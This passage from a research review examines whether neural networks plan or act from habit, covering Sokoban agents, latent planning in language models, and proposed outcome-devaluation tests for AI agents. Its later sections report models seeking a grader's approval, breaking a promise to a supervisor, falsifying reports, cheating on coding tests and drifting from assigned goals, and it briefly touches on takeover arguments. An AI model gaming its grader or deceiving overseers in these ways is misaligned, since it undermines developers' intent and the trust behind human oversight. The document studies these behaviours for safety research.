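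The two-step result has a familiar weakness in that a habit can produce choices that look like planning. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) had already reported the result for an earlier version of the network in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, and acknowledged this problem. The later analysis ruled out a player with one fixed response to each possible result of the last trial, but could not rule out one that tracks which second-stage situation currently gives more reward and has a fixed response for each.

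Wang and Kurth-Nelson therefore designed a harder task. The network moved around a map of 32 situations, with two actions available in each. The map never changed, but each episode had a new arrangement of one reward of 5, ten rewards of 1 and 21 penalties of 1. The network received this arrangement as part of its input and had five steps for computation, then five for action. There are roughly 1.4 billion possible arrangements (32 places for the large reward, times about 44 million ways to arrange the rest), far more than the number of training episodes.

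The network did almost as well as possible on arrangements it had never encountered. It beat an agent that always took the shortest path to the largest reward and one that used a successor representation. Its estimate of the reward it would collect became more accurate during the five thinking steps. These results are better evidence of planning than those from the two-step task, because a list of stored responses could not easily produce them.

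### The Sokoban agent

Most of the detailed work on learned planning concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The best-known version has three layers that run three times before each move. Each layer has a grid of units that matches the board, but nobody programmed the network to simulate moves or compare plans.

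Guez and colleagues' network solved 99 per cent of new levels. A network designed to simulate possible futures solved 84 per cent in the same tests. When Guez and colleagues increased the number of boxes to as many as seven, their network's performance fell by only 3.5 per cent.

When the player was forced to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the network solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, even though the board stayed the same and gave it no new information. A network that only reacted to the current board would not have benefited from waiting.

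Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra thinking time. Their network did all three, but an elaborate set of heuristics might do so too. Other researchers had to examine the network's internal workings to find out whether it relied on such heuristics.

### Reading the plan

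Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that represent one square in one layer, so it had little capacity to compute the solution itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the network's activity.

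When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these paths develop, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In one level, the network first produced an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the obvious route turned out to be blocked. These are selected examples, but on average over 1,000 levels, the predictions also became steadily more accurate when the player stood still for five steps.

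In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

They also explained why the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lost it points. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was still incomplete. The prediction score was 51 at the start of a circle, against 68 at similar moments elsewhere, and it then rose 60 per cent faster than usual. Forcing the player to stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions that lost fewer points for waiting than for moving, waiting replaced much of the walking.

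Pacing therefore gave the network more time to plan, much as rats pause at junctions in a maze they don't yet know well. Like Keramati and colleagues' simulated rat, the network faced a trade-off, because each circle lost points but a hasty push could lose the level. It learned to pace during training, without a separate rule for deciding when to plan.

### Why changing the plan is stronger evidence

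A probe shows that a network contains information about its future actions, but the network might not use that information to choose them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to edit the information and check whether the network's actions change.

On difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues altered the network's activity until a probe gave a different answer, then checked whether the player's next action changed to match. The probe's prediction scores below range from 0 to 100, and both missed and false predictions lower them.

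| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's next push | 86 | 49% |
| Direction of the player's next move at each square | 72 | 7% |
| Which box comes next | 74 | 6% |
| Which target comes next | 54 | 5% |

The probe for the next box made good predictions, but editing what it read hardly affected the player. Without the edits, researchers could have mistaken what it read for part of the plan. The probe for box pushes read something the network relied on. Edits to it succeeded 49 per cent of the time, which is probably an underestimate because the network often did not make pushes that would leave a box stuck. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. Once they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan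 and followed it.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the player normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activity so that it marked the short route as one the player would never take and pointed towards the start of the long one. The player then completed the level by the long route 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent after random edits of similar size. Similar edits to a box's route worked 56 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random ones. In the examples they examined, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the new route.

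Bush and colleagues could easily redirect the player's own movements, but Taufeeque and colleagues could hardly do so at all. Differences between their tests may explain this. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits from step to step in specially made levels where both routes worked, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues tested single actions in ordinary hard levels, where many alternatives are bad.

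Bush and colleagues think the planning process resembles a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which requires generating several plans and choosing the one with the best predicted result. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network instead uses heuristics to improve a single plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later explained much of how the network represents its future moves and builds its plan.

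This leaves it unclear whether the network is a mesa-optimizer. But it works out long sequences of moves for levels it has never seen, revises them when they fail, and acts on them. So habit-like training does not necessarily produce a habit-like network.

### Planning inside language models

Language models first learn by predicting text rather than from reward. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can plan openly by writing out its reasoning, but researchers have also looked for plans it never writes down.

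Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known example in 2025. They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model represented the word "rabbit" before it began writing the second line, and then ended the line with that word. When the researchers altered this representation, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

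In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans if it represents a later word, and that representation both causes the word to appear and shapes the text before it so that the word fits. They tested the open Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

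Hanna and Ameisen found features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) in the models that represented the planned word. Removing these features made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them fivefold corrected many errors, including in mid-sized models that usually failed. The features worked partly by activating other features that promote "a" or "an", so the effect was more than a direct association between "accountant" and "an".

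The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme at the end of the second, but the words in between fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time and rarely plan more than a few words ahead.

Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026) provides the clearest case of a probe finding a plan that a model doesn't use. They studied couplets in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break, before the model began the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from another couplet, such as replacing activity from a line ending in "fright" with activity from one ending in "fear".

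In Gemma-3-27B, this made the model rhyme with the other word up to 63 per cent of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which continued to use the rhyme word itself rather than the copy at the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63 per cent figure is imprecise, but the difference between the models is very large.

Evidence of planning deserves less weight when it shows only that a network's activity predicts its later output. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that, as two models generated random sequences, their activity predicted the next few items well and later items much less accurately. The predictions improved as the sequence grew. This could reflect short-range planning, but the sequence could also have become easier to predict.

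Like the Sokoban network, a model that prepares for "rabbit" does a modest form of planning. It chooses its next steps to suit a later one, but nobody has shown that it compares what would follow from different endings. The results are also weak evidence of what a model can do when it reasons in writing.

### A flexible route to a fixed goal

The Sokoban network can find a new way to its goal but cannot change the goal. It adapted its plan when Bush and colleagues tested it in levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play. None of the Sokoban researchers tried subtracting a point for each box on a target. With its weights frozen, the network would certainly go on pushing boxes onto targets as before, because its input shows the board but not the rewards. If training resumed, it would stop only after losing points many times, and the devaluation test is designed to rule out this kind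 of relearning.

By the usual definitions, the way the network gets boxes to targets is goal-directed, but its pursuit of that goal is habitual. People show the same mixture when they choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. The network does respond to whether its goal is possible, since it tends to walk in circles until time runs out when it has made a level unsolvable. But this is a response to what its actions can achieve rather than to the value of the result.

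The comparison with rats is not quite fair, because rats can learn that sugar is now bad while they are away from the lever. The Sokoban network has no such experience outside the puzzle, so its failure would reflect how its designers built and trained it, rather than a limit of model-free training.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network in the map of 32 situations received a new set of rewards in every episode and planned for them straight away. If a situation that had been worth 5 was now worth −1, the network could avoid it without first going there and losing a point. Training had given it practice at this kind of change. But it always pursued high numbers, and would have done so even if the experimenters had secretly made them bad. An agent can revise a goal only by reference to something else it values, as a rat values not feeling ill.

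A language model usually receives its task in its instructions, so in this respect it is more like the map network than the Sokoban network. The rhyme experiments do not show whether the model would abandon a task that had lost its value, because that requires a test of behaviour.

Arguments that an AI could take over assume it has a fixed goal, so a fixed goal is not reassuring. The Sokoban network has one within its small world, but those arguments also require a goal that extends beyond the current level, and the network's goal doesn't.

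### Whether size is enough

In the debate over shard theory, one commenter claimed that any large enough model-free learner will eventually plan, because model-free and model-based learning don't fundamentally differ in a sufficiently general learner. That reason is largely right, since a network trained with model-free methods can plan. But the experiments don't show that size alone is enough to produce planning.

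Size did help in Sokoban. With 10,000 training levels, the larger of two networks did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the smaller did 33.5 points worse. But design also mattered. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary one, the network solved only 74 per cent of levels, and a simple network of this kind gained nothing from extra thinking time. Among the language models, Llama-3.1-70B was more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but did not use the rhyme information at the line break. These results don't refute the commenter's claim, which is hard to test because the commenter could always reply that the networks were still too small.

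Planning may not require recurrence either. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, and in a recurrent network that played a simplified Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment. All these games take place on small grids with few possible moves, so a network can learn almost everything about how the game works.

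Sokoban also meets several of Hubinger and colleagues' conditions for a mesa-optimizer. The levels vary too much to memorise, mistakes are often permanent, and the network has memory and time to compute. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a similar reason why their language models planned so little. Planning is hard to learn, so models may learn it only after simpler improvements run out. A model learning from existing text also always receives the correct previous word, even where it would have chosen a bad one, so poor planning seldom affects its results. They expect more pressure to plan when a model learns by reinforcement from its own text, as many newer models do.

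Even if larger networks always learned to plan, greater size would not make their goals revisable. A Sokoban network a thousand times larger might solve much harder levels, but if its input stayed the same and its weights were frozen, it still could not learn that the boxes no longer mattered.

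## Testing AI agents for habit and goal-directedness, 2022 to 2026

The Sokoban researchers did not test whether their network would drop a goal that had lost its value. Other researchers have tried to find out what trained agents pursue. A well-known early case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case of behaviour that looked correct in training but followed a stand-in for what the designers wanted.

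The agent did not pursue coins, although only coins had earned it any reward. It may have had a habit of going right, which had always led to reward before, or it may have had the goal of reaching the end of the level and planned its jumps to get there. Moving the coin cannot distinguish these explanations, because an agent of either kind would ignore it. Moving the coin was also not outcome devaluation, because the coin still earned the same reward.

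A better test would use levels where the route to the end starts by going left. An agent with only a rule for going right would get stuck, while one aiming for the end would turn round. Even turning round could be part of a habit, so the experimenters would also have to make the end of the level worthless and see whether the agent still went there.

### Devaluing an outcome for a trained agent

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how to test an AI agent for habit and goal-directedness. It proposes using the agent to test rival explanations of why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for worthless outcomes. The agent first learns from the rewards its responses earn, without any text describing the behaviour under study. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters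 then devalue an outcome, either silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Finally, they test the agent without feedback.

Unlike rats, AI agents can start as identical copies, so any reliable difference between them must come from their training. Schulz and Scheuber also add two measurements to the usual test and derive what each explanation predicts.

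| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent ignores devaluation | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Its knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| Effect of silencing the pathway from cue to response | It still ignores devaluation | It responds to devaluation again |

Measuring the agent's knowledge guards against mistaking forgetting for habit, a problem that Rafei and colleagues found in people. Silencing a pathway is the counterpart of the lesions in rats, but it is possible only if the network has separate parts for habit and goal-directed control, which a language model may not have. Schulz and Scheuber have not run the experiment.

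Silent devaluation also requires a way for the agent to learn that the outcome has lost value, which the Sokoban network lacked. The agent has to encounter the outcome without performing the trained action, as the rats did when they ate sugar with the lever removed.

### Why telling a language model is not enough

Telling the agent that an outcome has lost its value is much easier, and experimenters often do this with people, as de Wit and colleagues did in their coin experiment. But developers train language models to follow instructions, and a model may treat "red tokens are now worthless" as a request to stop collecting them. It would then stop even if it had never been collecting them for their value.

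Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about how people behave in psychological experiments. In one study that Schulz and Scheuber re-examined, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after being given accounts of traumatic events, and lower again after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the original study could not distinguish an anxious model from one that continued a familiar kind of text. A model could likewise stop responding after devaluation because that is what usually happens in written accounts of such experiments.

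People's responses, too, can depend on how they learned something. In an experiment by Olsson and Phelps, people learned to fear a face by getting a shock, by watching someone else get one, or by being told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, the group that had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

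A design that separates goal-directedness from following instructions could use two tools and two colours of token. In training, one tool produces red tokens and the other produces blue ones, and the agent can exchange a token of either colour for a point. The experimenters then remove the tools and give the agent tokens of both colours to exchange. Blue tokens are still worth a point, but red ones are now worth nothing. Finally, the experimenters return the tools, which no longer produce tokens, and count how often the agent uses each one. For half the copies of the agent, blue tokens lose their value instead, which rules out a general loss of interest or a preference for one tool as explanations. Other copies skip the exchange phase and get a message instead.

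| What happens before the test | Habitual agent | Agent that wants points | Agent that only follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red tokens stop paying at the exchange | Keeps using the red tool | Stops | Keeps using it |
| A message says not to use the red tool, but red tokens still pay | Keeps using it | Keeps using it | Stops |
| A message says that red tokens no longer pay | Keeps using it | Stops | May stop, if it takes this as a request |

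The exchange and the order not to use the red tool each give opposite results for an agent that seeks points and one that only follows instructions. The message about red tokens does not, although it is the obvious way to run the test on a chatbot. A real model would probably respond to both value and instructions, and the design would measure how much each affects its behavior.

The experiment also needs what Schulz and Scheuber call a told copy, which gets no training but reads a description of the training history. If the told copy also avoids the red tool, reading is enough to produce the result, and the behaviour is little evidence of what training did. The told copy could still have goals, since it might have worked out from the description which tool was still worth using. If it does not avoid the tool, the experimenters must still check that it can use such descriptions in other tasks.

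### Ability, desire and belief

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability, has the facts wrong, or is not trying very hard. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria for goal-directed action cover the last two by requiring a belief that the action causes the outcome and a desire for that outcome.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate desire from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given. Their formula is

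goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and used its errors to calculate how tall its towers should be. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the calculated height is 16.8 and the model's towers average 16.2, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

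The eight models, all from early 2025 or before, measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. They also scored high, though not perfectly, on a task in which one action in five went wrong at random. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost without error, but did no better than the others when it also had to decide what to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable.

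This is limited evidence about desire, because a model that stops measuring early may care about short answers as well as tall towers, as a tired person may care about resting. Everitt and colleagues tried something close to devaluation by telling a model that its answer didn't matter. The model did worse. It did better when they told it to "really go for it", but still not as well as its abilities allowed. Both prompts can work as instructions about effort, so these results do not show that the model cared about the tower.

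In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined mistaken beliefs instead. They had the open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on 300 grids of different sizes, some open and some full of walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the model's performance. They then trained a probe to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity. The probe usually placed the goal and the model's position near the right squares, but it was much less accurate about walls.

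On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid decoded by the probe had been the real one. These moves may have been directed at the goal but based on a mistaken representation of the grid. The figure probably overstates how many mistakes arose this way, because some random mistakes would also suit the decoded grid. Overall, about 87 per cent of the model's moves suited the real grid and 83 per cent suited the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this difference to forcing the probe to choose a single square when the model's own representation is imprecise. They had little success in changing the model's moves by editing its internal activity, so they have not shown that it uses the decoded grid to choose its moves.

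Some of its errors looked more like habit. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it collected the key and got through every time. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Alternatively, it might have been acting on a false belief that the key would be useful. Letting the model learn from experience that keys no longer open anything, as in a devaluation experiment, would help to distinguish these explanations.

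### Changing goals after long practice

Experimenters can also give an agent one goal for a long time and then see whether it can switch to another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, did this with four language models that managed a simulated investment fund. Each model's lasting goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The experimenters instructed it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to replace the polluting companies with cleaner ones. The profit phase lasted for up to 64 rounds of trading, or more than 90,000 tokens.

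The longer the models had pursued profit, the worse they were at switching back to their lasting goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from that goal after only 16 rounds. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right companies after the profit phase, but when that phase was longest, it sometimes failed to sell all the wrong ones. The other models were also worse at selling old investments than at buying suitable new ones.

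This resembles the overtraining effect in rats. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. The models then drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. In another version, they kept the messages the models had received but replaced all the models' replies with random strings. The more of these strings there were, the more the models failed to invest as instructed when their turn came.

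The nonsense replies had not been rewarded and served no goal, so the models seem to have continued the pattern only because it was already in their input. That is closer to Miller and colleagues' account, in which repetition alone builds habits, than to model-free learning from reward. But the models' weights did not change, so any such habit existed only in the input and would disappear in a new conversation. Arike and colleagues also consider this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

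Other results fit habit less well. A person who drives towards their old home out of habit still knows where they live now. But GPT-4o mini usually named something close to profit when the researchers asked for its goal at the end of a run in which messages had also pressed it to pursue profit. It may have lost track of its goal, or inferred one from its own record of buying profitable companies. An agent could also keep pursuing profit because it had not checked the size of the fund, in which case the fault would lie in its beliefs. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour can outlast the goal it served, but not which of these causes was responsible.

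Pressure could make the models drift from their goal even without practice. In another version, the models had one goal throughout but received news articles and emails from investors that favoured the other. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget that went to suitable companies, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. With profit as the assigned goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models to ignore everything except their goal reduced drift considerably. The drift probably reflects a conflict between instructions and other values the models had learned, since the most effective messages appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest.

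### What a model expects its grader to reward

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated program, scores its answers. The model could learn to do what its developers intend, or it could learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Højmark and colleagues call the second reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

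To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They trained models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. One copy of a model was trained on documents saying that the grader preferred one way of writing code and the model's users preferred another. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared their style. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the models could not simply imitate an example.

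This method avoids much of the trouble with telling a model about the grader in the prompt, where the model could take the statement as an instruction or recognise it as a test. Giving the two parties opposite preferences also solves a problem found in early trials with one party at a time. In those trials, a model that had learned that European law favoured a certain style inferred that OpenAI's leaders must favour it too. Højmark and colleagues checked the full method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. It generally identified the party each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users often still chose what the grader preferred.

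They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The results changed much less when the documents set other parties against each other.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then could not finish its task without the tool.

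| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A test that required the model to falsify reports showed a similar pattern. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader. One such model shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

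These results bear directly on the belief criterion, because when the researchers changed the model's belief about which action would earn approval, the model changed its action before it could learn by trying. A model with a fixed habit of breaking promises would not have done so. The model's choice when the parties conflict also gives some evidence about desire, because it shows whose approval counts for more.

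But the experiment did not devalue approval itself. Researchers could do so by teaching a model that grades no longer affect its training or anything else. A model that sought approval to avoid modification should then stop seeking it, while one that valued approval for its own sake, or sought it out of habit, should continue. The experiment also does not show that the model searches over plans, because a rule such as "find out what the grader likes, then do it" could produce the same behavior.

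### Why varied training favours general strategies

Researchers have begun to explain mathematically why a tendency such as reward-seeking would grow during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and mentions the grader in 20, and that 12 of those 20 succeed, compared with 32 of the other 80. The model then mentions the grader in 20 per cent of all its answers but in 27 per cent of the successful ones (12 of 44). Training it to produce answers like the successful ones will make such mentions more common, even if they did not cause the success. In a small simulation, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and traits that correlated negatively became rarer.

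Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments. For example, if a model practises 1,000 times, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind gets 100 chances to be reinforced. With 500 kinds of task, it gets two. A strategy that works everywhere, such as finding out what the grader checks, gets 1,000 chances in both cases. Variety plays a similar role in Hubinger and colleagues' formula for mesa-optimizers.

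A general strategy may still be too rare at first for training to find it. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training can make up for this. For every tenfold decrease in how common reward-seeking is at the start, multiplying the variety of training by a constant factor is enough for reward-seeking to dominate in the end.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested agents in games where a familiar tool, a key, usually worked but they sometimes needed another. Reinforcement learning taught them to switch tools when switching was rewarded, provided that they had seen it succeed often enough. They learned this even though they had used the key in most rewarded games, which Thorndike's law of effect might suggest would make them keep using it. When successful switches were very rare, training strengthened the familiar choice. Reward can therefore produce either flexibility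 or something like a habit, depending on what the agent happens to try.

Variety does not favour reward-seeking in particular, because doing what the user asked also works across many tasks and earns the same reward whenever the grader judges correctly. A general strategy could also be a habit that involves no planning, such as opening the grading script at the start of every task. Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction therefore counts against the idea that training produces only narrow tricks, but does not establish what will replace them.

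### Doubts about measuring goals

Some critics think these experiments cannot establish what an AI system is trying to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argued in 2025 that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. As Arghal and colleagues summarise their argument, behavioural measures fail when a goal is coarse or poorly specified, when an agent is uncertain, or when several agents interact. The CoinRun agent's behaviour, for example, fits the goals of going right, reaching the end and getting far from the start. An observer who chooses a vague enough goal can make almost any behaviour fit it.

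This is a strong objection to scoring a system for goal-directedness in general. It is weaker against a devaluation test, in which researchers choose one outcome in advance and check whether a particular action depends on its value. Two observers can disagree about whether an agent really has goals and still agree that it stopped using the red tool. But an agent that ignores the chosen outcome may be pursuing another that nobody thought of. With Arghal and colleagues' method, researchers judge an agent by what it seems to believe, which helps with uncertainty, but they still have to supply the goal.

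In the same year, Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers had relied on anecdotes, read human abilities into animals and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and that studies of scheming risked the same mistakes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim to use sign language, concluded from video recordings that much of Nim's signing followed cues from his teachers. A model that schemes after reading a prompt full of hints may also be following cues.

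Controlled comparisons are the best answer to this problem. Højmark and colleagues print passages in which a model reasons about deceiving its supervisor, but they label these as cherry-picked. They base their case on a comparison between copies of the model that had learned opposite things about the grader, with about 300 runs in each condition. Theories of animal learning can also supply some of the missing theory, because they specify which changes in behaviour would be evidence of a belief and which would be evidence of a desire.

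Many other studies remain open to the criticism. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies, 11 of them from AI safety, that had described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. Most compared the machine with an identical copy that had not gone through the same experience. But none of the studies of language models tested a copy that had only been told about the experience, or asked other models to predict the result, to check whether the behaviour was simply what the training text would lead one to expect.
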